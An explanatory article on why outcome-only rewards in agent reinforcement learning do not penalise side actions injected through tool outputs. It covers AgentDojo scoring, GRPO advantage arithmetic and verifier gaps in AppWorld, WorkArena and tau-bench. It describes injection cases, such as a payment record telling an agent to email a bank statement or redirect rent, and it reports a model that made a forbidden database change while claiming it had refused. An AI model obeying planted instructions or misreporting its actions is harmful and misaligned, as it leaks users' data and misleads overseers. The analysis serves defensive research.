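# Why task-completion rewards do not penalise the extra actions an injected instruction adds

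## What are task-completion rewards and injected side actions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a bank's payment system, so that it can carry out tasks for a user. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In many cases the score depends only on whether the agent finished the task. This becomes a problem when an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads during the task. An agent that obeys the planted instruction and also finishes the user's task can earn the same score as one that only finishes the task.

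### How an agent works

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist planted instructions, describes an agent as acting in turns. The agent starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of available tools and the user's request (the user task). At each turn, the model reads everything so far, usually writes out its reasoning, and then either calls a tool or gives its final answer, which ends the loop. A tool call is a short structured command, such as one to list all transactions between two dates. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads at its next turn.

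A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish by telling the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database now holds a reservation.

### How training scores a run

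*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats the language model being trained as a policy, which is a trainable rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The developer gives the model a task in a simulated environment, often letting it make several attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A success check, either a program or a judge, scores each attempt on whether it completed the user task, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

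*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. As a sum over tasks and runs, it is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{q} d(q)\sum_{y} p_\theta(y\mid q)\,R(y)$$

Here d(q) is how often task q comes up in training, p(y | q) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ and its tools, produces trajectory y for that task, and R(y) is the reward for that trajectory. Training adjusts θ to maximise the average reward. The reward is one number for the whole run, and in this case it depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one.

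A score of this kind is called a task-completion reward, or outcome reward. *SEARL* (2026) includes a typical one, which gives a fixed positive amount if the agent completes the task correctly and zero otherwise. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for anything else. According to *ResT* (2025), most approaches to training tool-using agents assign a single outcome reward after several turns of tool calls. Such rewards are attractive because the developer only has to specify what a finished task looks like and can leave the steps to the model.

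Developers also add other reward terms, usually to improve tool use. *Agent World Model* ends a run with a reward of −1 if the agent writes a tool call in the wrong format. *SEARL* gives small rewards at each step, including one for any tool call that executes successfully and returns valid output. Neither term depends on whether the user wanted the call. A correctly formatted call that successfully emails a stranger would avoid the formatting penalty and earn the small reward for execution.

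### Indirect prompt injection

Much of the text an agent reads comes from neither the developer nor the user. Web pages, incoming emails, shared files and payment records all enter the model's context alongside the instructions it is supposed to follow. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the agent may act on it as if the user had given it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, explain that this works because language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The word "indirect" distinguishes the attack from a user typing a manipulative prompt into a chatbot. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls attacks of this type "agent hijacking" when they lead an agent into harmful actions.

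In the threat model of Dhouib and colleagues, the attacker controls only some of what the tools return and cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the model itself. The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, because some are legitimate. For example, a website may tell the agent to enter a confirmation code it has just emailed to the user, and the user's task may depend on doing so.

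A side action is anything an agent does to serve an injected instruction and not the user's task. For example, suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent can list transactions, send email and edit standing payments. It requests the March transactions, and one record has an instruction hidden in its description field, which someone outside the bank filled in. In variant A, the instruction is to email the user's bank statement to an outside address. In variant B, it is to change the payee of a standing payment, so that next month's rent, say, goes to someone else. Either would be a side action, because the user didn't ask for it.

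Variant A leaks private information but leaves the account unchanged, while Variant B alters the account. Neither changes the March total, and the agent can still add it up and report it correctly.

### Four ways a run can end

A run that contains an injected instruction has four possible outcomes, because whether the agent completes the user task is logically independent of whether it carries out the injected instruction.

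| User task completed? | Injected instruction carried out? | Outcome | Banking example, variant A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Task only | The user gets the right total; the statement stays private |
| Yes | Yes | Both completed | The user gets the right total; a stranger gets the statement |
| No | Yes | Injection only | A stranger gets the statement; the user gets no total or a wrong one |
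| No | No | Neither | No leak, and no correct total |

The subject here is "both completed", which a reward that depends only on the first question cannot distinguish from "task only" (though whether a particular success check would detect the changed payee in variant B depends on what it inspects). Users are also least likely to notice "both completed", and *Learning to Inject* (2026) rates attacks that leave the user task intact as more dangerous for this reason. "Injection only", by contrast, leaves the user with a missing or wrong answer, and a task-completion reward would give that run a lower score.

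Injections are already present on the public web, though most would not produce "both completed". Google searched successive snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It mostly found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and the archive omits most social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed injections, most of them from a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses. More than half ordered AI systems to produce corrupted output such as random numbers, and only 13 sought to extract data. An agent that prints random numbers as ordered will probably fail its user task, so a task-completion reward already penalises it. Requests for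 a payment on the side are closer to the banking example. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site, discovered by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text telling coding agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models paid, but the attacker's real wallet showed no payment of the amount requested.

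### How AgentDojo keeps the two questions apart

The standard test suite for measuring this is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools and a stored state, such as the contents of an inbox or a list of past payments, and the tester can insert injections at marked places in that state. The March question resembles a banking task listed in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the suite in a public library of AI tests, which asks for the user's total spending in March 2022. The injected tasks in the same setting include sending a payment that contains private details to an outside account.

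Every user task has a utility function, a short program that checks the agent's answer and the state before and after the run, then returns true or false. Every injected task has a separate security function, which checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs over a language model as judge because a successful injection might also fool the judge. *AgentDojo* pairs each user task with each injected task in the same setting. The banking setting's 16 user tasks and 9 injected tasks make 144 test cases, and all four settings make 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the suite has since grown to more than 900 pairs.

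The separation matters because the utility function, used alone as a training score, would be a task-completion reward, and the security function's result would not affect it. Newer tests also keep the two separate. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) computes attack success independently of task success and notes that one run can achieve both.

Three measurements come out of these checks:

- Benign utility is the share of runs without any injected instruction in which the agent completes the user task.
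- Utility under attack is the share of runs containing an injected instruction in which the agent completes the user task.
- Attack success rate is the share of runs containing an injected instruction in which the agent carries it out.

None of them is enough on its own. As Dhouib and colleagues point out, a model that stops calling tools or gives up early will have a low attack success rate because it does very little. The rate also depends on the attack as much as on the model. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases against an agent running on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the strongest of a set of new attacks developed against that model succeeded in 81%. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five injected tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

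Published work defines utility under attack in different ways. The definition above follows Dhouib and colleagues and Inspect Evals. The original AgentDojo paper defines it as solving the user task "without any adversarial side effects", which, read literally, would exclude every run that completed both the user task and the injected task. *Learning to Inject* scores each pair of tasks over several attack attempts. If any attempt carries out the injected task, the pair counts as a success only if at least one attempt completed both tasks. This gives the same number as the definition above when each pair gets one attempt, but can differ when there are more.

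Even under the plain definition, utility under attack and attack success rate only set limits on how often an agent completes both the user task and the injected instruction in the same run. Dhouib and colleagues report that an undefended Gemma model (Google's family of open models) completed the user task in 64.0% of AgentDojo's attacked runs and carried out the injected instruction in 39.5%. Those figures add up to 103.5%, so the share of runs that did both must be between 3.5% and 39.5%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the figures that Inspect Evals reproduces from the original leaderboard are 50.08% and 47.69%. These add up to less than 100%, so the share that did both could be anywhere from zero to 47.69%.

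## Why does the extra action cost the agent no reward?

Let c(τ) be the success check's verdict on a trajectory τ: 1 if the agent completed the user task and 0 if it did not. A task-completion reward is a function f of that verdict alone:

$$R(\tau)=f(c(\tau))$$

Two trajectories with the same verdict get the same reward, whatever else the agent did in them and however harmful it was. In the banking example, a run that reports the correct March total scores f(1) whether or not it also leaks the bank statement.

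An extra action doesn't lower a task-completion reward if it doesn't change whether the user's task is judged successful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injection attacks along nine dimensions, gives two examples that differ only in this respect. In both, a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. If an injected instruction redirects the report to an outside address, the supervisor receives nothing and the user's task fails. If the instruction adds the outside address as a second recipient, the supervisor still gets the report and the task succeeds. A task-completion reward falls in the first case and stays at its maximum in the second, although the same report leaks in both.

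In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about safety training in general. They argue that a single score at the end of a run combines many separate decisions into one number, so a run that follows an injected instruction for a while and then stops can score about the same as one that refuses immediately.

Even when the scores are equal, the effect of training on the agent depends on how the training algorithm uses those scores to update the model.

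### From scores to updates

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of training on automatically checkable problems. It runs the same task several times, producing a group of G runs, and scores each one. It then works out each run's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score μ and dividing by the group's standard deviation σ:

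$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters, multiplying the contribution of each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that run by the advantage. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues exclude tool output from this step because the model didn't write it, so training never adjusts the model to produce the injected instruction, but it does adjust how likely the model is to make the tool call that carries the instruction out.

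When the only reward comes at the end of a run, GRPO multiplies the training update for every step by the same number, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. This is because the reward still to come is the same at every step, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from it each time. Irrelevant filler therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If a banking run succeeds, training strengthens the call that listed the transactions and the call that emailed the statement with the same multiplier. Zhang and Shou (2026) point out in *ReGRPO* that a final reward of 0 does not show which step went wrong. Similarly, a final reward of 1 does not show which steps were unnecessary.

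It is tempting to blame this on crude credit assignment, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes as a largely unsolved problem for long runs. But perfect credit assignment would not produce a penalty either. The textbook advantage of an action a in a situation s, from which Mishra and colleagues start, is

$$A(s,a)=q(s,a)-v(s)$$

where q(s, a) is the expected final reward if the agent takes that action and v(s) is the expected final reward from that situation, averaged over whatever the agent might do. Suppose that emailing the statement neither helps nor hinders the March total. Then the expected reward is the same whether the agent sends the email or not, and the advantage of sending it is exactly zero. Better credit assignment would stop the email from sharing in the credit for a correct total. It could not make the email's advantage negative, because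 the reward contains no loss to trace back to it.

### Eight runs of one task

Suppose a developer runs the March task eight times with the same injected instruction in the payment records. The agent obeys the instruction in four runs and ignores it in the other four. It reports the correct total in six runs. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each successful run has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577, and each failed run has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.732.

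Those numbers are fixed once six runs succeed. The effect on the side action depends on where the two failures fall.

| Obeying runs that succeed | Ignoring runs that succeed | Sum of the obeying runs' advantages | Net push from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 × 0.577 − 1.732 = 0 | None |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 × 0.577 = +2.31 | Towards obeying |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 × 0.577 − 2 × 1.732 = −2.31 | Away from obeying |

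In the first row, training strengthens the email call in three runs and weakens it three times as much in the fourth, so the effects cancel. In the second row, training strengthens the call overall. In the third, it weakens the call overall, but only because the runs that obeyed the injected instruction got the total wrong more often. Four runs emailed the statement in every row, and the email did not affect the reward in any of them.

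A result by Bay and Yearick gives the general rule. They prove that when every run scores either 1 or 0, the GRPO update for a task equals σ times the difference between two averages, one over the successful runs and one over the failed runs. (The quantity averaged is each run's gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that run more likely.) If obeying is treated as a single yes-or-no decision, this becomes

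$$\text{push towards obeying}=\sigma\,\big(\text{share obeying among successes}-\text{share obeying among failures}\big)$$

For the second row, the result is 0.433 × (4/6 − 0/2) = 0.289 per run, or 2.31 over eight runs. So the reward neither favours nor penalises the side action itself, and the direction of drift depends on how obeying correlates with success. The formula is a simplification. In real runs the agent meets the injected instruction at different points, after different reasoning, so the cancellation in the first row would only be approximate.

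Even if obeying has no effect on success, the two failures will by chance fall both among the attempts that obeyed or both among those that didn't 43% of the time. Training on that group then pushes the agent toward or away from obeying, but these pushes should average out over many groups.

If all eight runs in a group succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, even if all eight runs leaked the statement. Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group's runs all succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the agent's success rate on the task and G is the number of runs. With eight runs, that is about 10% at a success rate of 75% and about 66% at 95%. An agent that has mastered the user task and leaks every time would therefore get almost no correction from a task-completion reward, however long training went on.

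Researchers disagree about whether a neutral reward leaves behaviour unchanged. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses one account in which this limit allows larger changes to tokens that are already likely than to rare ones, so that even random rewards amplify the model's existing habits. If so, an agent that usually obeys injected instructions might drift towards obeying them nearly always. Other researchers attribute the reported gains from random rewards to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations, and in their experiments such rewards did not consistently help. Many developers also add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which would tend to keep the agent near its starting rate of obedience.

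### Why obedience might go with success or failure

Following injected instructions can correlate positively with reward when the user task itself requires the agent to follow directions in a tool result, such as a website's request for a confirmation code. Runs of the same task differ mainly in what the model happened to write. In some runs, the model may decide early on to follow every instruction on the page, so it enters the code and finishes the task, but also carries out any injected instruction. In others, it may be more guarded and do neither. Training then strengthens the early decision, which makes the model more likely to obey injections even though the side action contributed nothing to the success.

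Thoroughness could have a similar but milder effect. An agent that opens every payment record is more likely to get the total right, but also more likely to come across an injected instruction. Rewarding correct totals would make the agent more thorough and so expose it to more injections, even if its chance of obeying each one stayed the same.

When the extra action does make the agent fail the user's task, it is because the agent runs out of turns or tokens, or loses focus. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research method for training tool-using models, limits each training run to 10 assistant turns. A side action that takes two or three of those turns may leave too few for a long user task. *APR* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning rather than injections, provides evidence that a model can solve a problem and still fail because it runs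 out of tokens. When a small model hit its limit of 8,192 tokens, an average of 23.2% of the cut-off responses already contained the correct answer, but the model had kept checking and never submitted it. The agent can also lose track of what the user wanted, or mix injected material into its answer.

This second set of causes gives some protection, but only if the agent is bad at doing two things at once. A more capable agent that can send an email in one turn and then return to its sum would lose this protection.

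### When training contains no injections

If no training task contains an injected instruction, there are no runs in which the agent obeys or ignores one, so the sums in the table don't apply. Training can then change how the agent handles injections only indirectly, through generalisation, when behaviour strengthened on ordinary tasks carries over to attacks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, using OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and messages and acts for its user. In training, which involved no attacker, a simulated user asked the agent both to read something and to complete the task described in it. The user praised the agent if it did everything requested and otherwise named the missing action. In testing, new files and messages contained similar tasks, but the user asked only for the contents or a summary, so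 carrying out the embedded task was now a side action.

The base model scored each turn +1, 0 or −1 based on what came next, such as a tool result or the user's praise, and the training system used that score directly as the advantage. Although this was not a pure task-completion reward, it was similar in that the praise depended only on whether the agent had finished what the user asked for.

After 64 training updates, the average attack success rate over five tasks rose from 7.2% to 46.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small. The rate increased in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On one task, which involved creating a file in the user's online drive, the original GPT-OSS-120B agent carried out the embedded instruction in 64.7% of conversations when the user had asked for it and in 8.8% when the user had not. After training,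 both figures were 100% on the same files.

The formal argument explains why this can happen when applied to rules of behaviour instead of single runs. One rule is to do whatever the file says, and another is to do what the file says only if the user has asked for that. Every training request included the user's permission, so both rules produced the same actions and rewards, and nothing in training favoured the safer second rule.

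Control experiments support this reading, although Wang and colleagues ran them with a different learning method. In that method, a separate language model reads the agent's past conversations and writes reusable notes for it, while the agent's own parameters stay fixed. Praise for carrying out embedded tasks raised the attack success rate of a Qwen3.8-27B agent from 0% to 35.8%. When the user criticised the same behaviour, the rate stayed at 0%. Adding twelve ordinary reading tasks, with no embedded instructions, barely changed the 35.8% rate (35.0%), while adding twelve in which the user praised the agent for leaving an embedded instruction alone lowered it to 5.8%. With the same note-writing method, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, became more likely both to complete the user's task and to carry out the side action. The share of conversations in which it delivered the user's summary rose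 from 44.2% to 97.5%, and its rate of adding an unauthorised person to a chat channel rose from 0% to 62.5%.

### What an extra tool call costs

In practice, many rewards also include terms for efficiency, and these can put a small price on any additional action. Abdelaziz and colleagues use one in training on 20 simulated services, including a bank. Their reward compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list for the task. It adds up five parts: whether the calls are valid (weight 0.5), whether they cover the reference list in the right order (0.5), whether the tools' names appear on that list (0.2), whether the arguments match (0.1), and a deduction for too many calls (0.15). A perfect run scores 1.3. The deduction is

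$$-0.5\times\frac{\max(0,\;n_{\text{calls}}-B)}{B},\qquad B=n+\lceil n/2\rceil$$

where n is the number of calls on the reference list and B is a budget. Because the budget always exceeds n by at least one, an agent that otherwise makes only the reference calls can add one more with no deduction at all.

The extra action may lower the tool-name part of the reward. Suppose the March task has one reference call, which lists the transactions, and the agent adds a valid call that sends an email. Only half its calls now use a tool on the reference list, so it loses half of 0.2, or 0.1 out of 1.3. With three reference calls, it loses 0.05. It loses nothing if the extra action uses a tool that the user's task already needs. For example, an agent that pays the user's bill and then makes a second payment to a stranger would still get the full 1.3.

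Other recent rewards have different prices. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, train models to check scientific claims with image tools, and multiply the main part of the reward by

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n^*}\right)$$

where m is the number of calls in the run and n* is the smallest number in any correct run of the group. (This version applies when both are above zero.) *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) simply deducts 0.1, from a maximum of 1, for each call beyond the reference number. The table applies all three formulas to one added call that works correctly and uses a tool outside the reference list.

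| Reward | Two calls where one is enough | Four calls where three are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 7.7% of the maximum | 3.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | 10% | 10% |

Zhou and colleagues' formula has another weakness, because its standard of efficiency, n*, comes from the group itself. If every correct run in the group includes the side action, n* goes up by one and the formula no longer penalises that action.

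Length penalties usually reduce the reward even less. Zhou and colleagues deduct nothing until a response passes 3,328 tokens, and Agarwal and colleagues deduct nothing for a turn under 400 tokens. A short call to send an email would normally fit within either limit. Some reward terms, like SEARL's bonus for successful calls, even reward the extra action.

Developers have reason not to raise these per-call penalties much, because agents often need extra calls to look things up. When Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the slack from their budget, their 4-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of multi-step tool use fell from 29.0 to 22.4. A per-call penalty is also the same for a call that leaks data as for one that harmlessly rechecks the records.

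A small penalty for the extra call can still have a large effect under GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of scores in the group. Suppose all eight runs of the banking task succeed, and the four that obey the injection by emailing the statement each lose 0.05. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the obeying runs have an advantage of −1 each, for a sum of −4, and the others have +1 each. A penalty of 0.005 would give the same advantages. *APR* derives this result for length penalties: when every run in a group is correct, the size of the penalty cancels out. In the earlier group, where three of the four runs on each side succeeded, a penalty of 0.05 would bring the obeying runs' sum only to about −0.23, because the gap between successes and failures is much larger than the penalty.

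If an agent nearly always finishes the user task, an incidental penalty on tool calls could therefore become the main pressure against side actions. That pressure would be unreliable, because it disappears whenever the runs that ignore the injected instruction happen to make an extra call too. Developers also have reasons to remove the penalty. *EFRame* (2025) treats the same effect as a source of error, because it can penalise a correct response merely for being longer, and uses right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible. *APR* switches to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every run succeeds. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, would shrink the advantages in this example from ±1 to ±0.025, because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

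## Which success checks would notice the extra action?

So far the side action has not affected the success check's verdict, c(τ), but in practice it may, depending on what the check inspects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) borrows software engineering's distinction between a postcondition (the run makes the requested change) and a frame condition (the run leaves everything else as it was). A correct run satisfies both.

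Let Δ be the set of changes a run makes to stored data and Δ* the set that the user task requires. A check on the postcondition alone passes a run if

$$\Delta^*\subseteq\Delta$$

whereas a check that also enforces the frame condition requires Δ = Δ*. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing tools, uses the looser rule: a task succeeds if the agent's changes cover all the required ones. The March question in the banking example requires no changes, so Δ* is empty and the looser rule passes every run, including one that redirects the rent.

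### Matching the final answer

The simplest success check compares the agent's final answer with the correct one. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional way to reward a model in training, especially on mathematical problems. This check doesn't cover stored data, so it cannot detect a leaked statement or a changed payee.

A check of only the agent's visible steps and final report cannot even confirm that a requested change took place. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on office work, includes a task in which the agent must turn off a user's automatic email reply. In one failed run, every visible step looked correct and the agent told the user it had succeeded, but it had stored a value of the wrong type. Only a check of the final database revealed the error.

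### Testing named conditions on the final state

Other checks are lists of tests that a task's author writes about the final state. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, uses such tests. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. According to Abrich, the tests check which database tables changed, confirm that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request, and match each new request to an expected share.

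These tests do include part of a frame condition. Tests like them would fail a March run that changed the payee, because no table should change. They give less protection when the user's task writes to the same table as the side action.

Abrich tested whether AppWorld's checks notice an extra action by repeating the last write of a correct run in 48 tasks, built from 16 templates. The repeat added data in five templates, and AppWorld's tests rejected it in three and accepted it in two. In the dinner task, an agent that sent four requests instead of three still passed, because the test groups requests by recipient and the duplicate merged with the original. A request to a stranger should fail because it would create a separate entry. However, Abrich planted only repeats, so other extra actions in AppWorld remain untested. Adding one test per template to count new records caught all six duplicates,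 and the correct runs still passed.

The gap matters for training because CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which contains the three dinner tasks. All three methods calculate the reward from the test results alone, so a run with the duplicate would receive the maximum reward. There is little evidence that agents would exploit this. In older published runs, agents repeated a payment request in 29 of the 249 runs that created one, but all 29 failed AppWorld's tests. Abrich did not test whether training would make an agent repeat requests more often.

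WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, has a check specifically for unrequested changes, but it can miss them. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent changes a form field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. When run after every field, the check caught most of these changes but still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. A modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs and passed all 12 correct ones. Researchers have also trained agents with GRPO on WorkArena tasks, including the forms in this experiment.

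Both benchmarks were much better at checking postconditions. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs in which Abrich planted missing or incorrect work, and the other nine turned out to be harmless. The difference is partly due to the method, since Abrich read the checking code before choosing what to plant.

### Comparing the whole final state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, take a stricter approach. Their benchmark, also written tau-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The reward is the product of two scores, each 0 or 1:

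$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

The action score is 1 only if the final database is identical to the reference outcome. The output score is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a refund amount. Extra reads do not lower the reward, but an extra write that changes the final database makes the reward zero.

In the eight banking runs, three of the four obeying runs and three of the four others got the March total right, so the obeying runs' advantages summed to zero. If the side action changes the payee and the check compares the whole database, however, all four obeying runs score 0 and three of the others score 1. The mean is then 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each obeying run has an advantage of −0.775, for a sum of −3.10, so training pushes away from obeying. If the side action is the email and the database does not record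 sent mail, the sum stays at zero.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, write that tau-bench checks the target state but not whether unrelated data changed. That conflicts with Yao and colleagues' own definition and with *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), which describes the test as matching hashes of every table the agent can change. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The criticism is fair only for effects outside those tables.

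Developers have trained agents with this kind of check. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, but dropped the output score because it interfered with learning to use tools. Taken literally, their reward checks what the agent changed but not what it answered, the reverse of answer matching. On a task like the March question, an agent that changed nothing and never gave a total would score 1.

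Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, also trained on the airline tasks and added small rewards for individual turns. They first gave a reward of 0.1 for a state-changing call that was not in the reference solution, such as one that would redirect the rent. They then analysed 5,952 runs, found such calls more often in failed runs, and changed the reward to −0.1.

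### Asking a model to judge

A language model can also serve as the success check, but if it reads only the agent's final response, its verdict depends on what the agent reports. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared database states before and after 2,128 runs and found one family of models that made a forbidden change while saying it had refused. Grading by transcript or by a judge scores those runs as safe refusals, even though the database comparison shows damage.

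Unlike a database comparison, a judge that reads the whole trajectory can detect the call that emailed the statement even if no table records it. But the developer has to ask the judge about extra actions, because a judge asked only whether the agent completed the user's task could detect the email and still correctly answer yes.

Model judges also miss side effects when asked to find mistakes. Abrich cites a test called AgentHorizon that included 232 runs with bad side effects. GPT-5.5, the best judge for this category, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them. Many of these runs were made by pairing a recorded run with another task's instructions, so the rate for injected instructions could differ. Even so, model judges are already used in training. In the OpenClaw experiments described above, the base model scored the agent's turns.

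### The banking example under each check

The table assumes that every run reports the correct March total. "Pass" means that the run gets full credit despite the extra action.

| What the check inspects | Extra read | Statement emailed to an outsider | Payee changed | Payee changed, then restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Required changes only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
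| Which tables changed, as in AppWorld | Pass | Fail only if a table records sent mail | Fail | Pass if the test compares only start and end |
| Whole final database, as in tau-bench | Pass | Fail only if the database records sent mail | Fail | Pass |
| Final response, read by a model | Pass | Pass unless the agent mentions it | Pass unless the agent mentions it | Pass unless the agent mentions it |
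| Whole run, read by a model asked about side actions | Probably pass | Fail if the judge spots it | Fail if the judge spots it | Fail if the judge spots it |

A check on the end state usually should pass a run that includes an extra read, but it doesn't measure how much private data the agent opened. *DetourBench* (2026) measures efficiency by dividing the smallest number of actions that could solve a task by the number the agent took. On eight of its 25 tasks, all five models succeeded every time, but their efficiency differed by 0.07 to 0.19.

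Changing a payee's details and then restoring them is more worrying, because a payment could go out in between. Khurdi makes a related point with a task that requires an agent to get a board's approval before changing a system. Resetting the record afterwards doesn't supply the missing approval. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) avoids the problem by giving agents no tool that restores an earlier state, but real banking software allows such corrections.

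To catch a change that was later reversed, a check needs some record of what happened during the run. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox as checking for forbidden events as well as intermediate milestones. AppWorld already counts writes to each table, and Abrich used those counts for the audit. Changing a payee and changing it back would add two writes to a count that should not have changed.

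### Test suites that look for forbidden effects

AgentDojo's paired checks can identify runs that complete both the user task and the injected task. Several newer suites also measure more than task completion, but they group the results differently.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 tasks in 1,000 families of four. The tasks in each family share the same tools and workflow. One is ordinary and permitted, one is permitted but looks risky, one is forbidden but looks routine, and one is openly harmful. Separate automatic judges for utility and safety read the full run and the resulting state, and each gives a score from 0 to 3, where 2 or more is a pass. Human scores were within one point of the automatic scores in 91.0% of comparisons for utility and 96.7% for safety.

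Across 17 combinations of model and agent software, high safety often came with poor performance on permitted work. GPT-5.5 passed the safety check on 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted ones. Kimi K3 matched its safety score and completed 58.7% of the permitted tasks. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2%, but its safety score was 66.4%. These figures don't show how often agents avoid forbidden actions and still complete the work, because a safe refusal on a forbidden task can also count as a utility success.

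*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, which has 656 cases in areas such as finance, healthcare and smart-home control. Of these, 86 test only a decision about a proposed action. For the rest, a fixed program replays each run and checks whether the agent gathered the necessary evidence before acting, used the right tools and arguments, and followed the required order. It combines the results into a single strict verdict. The best of ten configurations, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 67.2% of cases, and the worst passed 37.7%.

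In 175 of the cases, the agent must investigate and then take no action with outside consequences. The March question has a similar structure. This kind of check would fail a run that emailed the statement or changed the payee, even if the agent later restored the original payee. But it also fails an agent that stops investigating too early, so the pass rates on these cases (34.3% to 72.6%) do not measure side actions alone.

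BLINDSPOT, by Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), classifies each run as a safe completion, an unsafe completion, a correct refusal, an over-refusal, or indeterminate if a technical failure prevents a conclusion. It combines records of tool calls and state changes with model judges, and people review the cases where the judges' confidence is low. The suite has 35 scenarios and 22 attack families, some of which work through material the agent reads. Its more than 2,500 runs average 14.7 turns.

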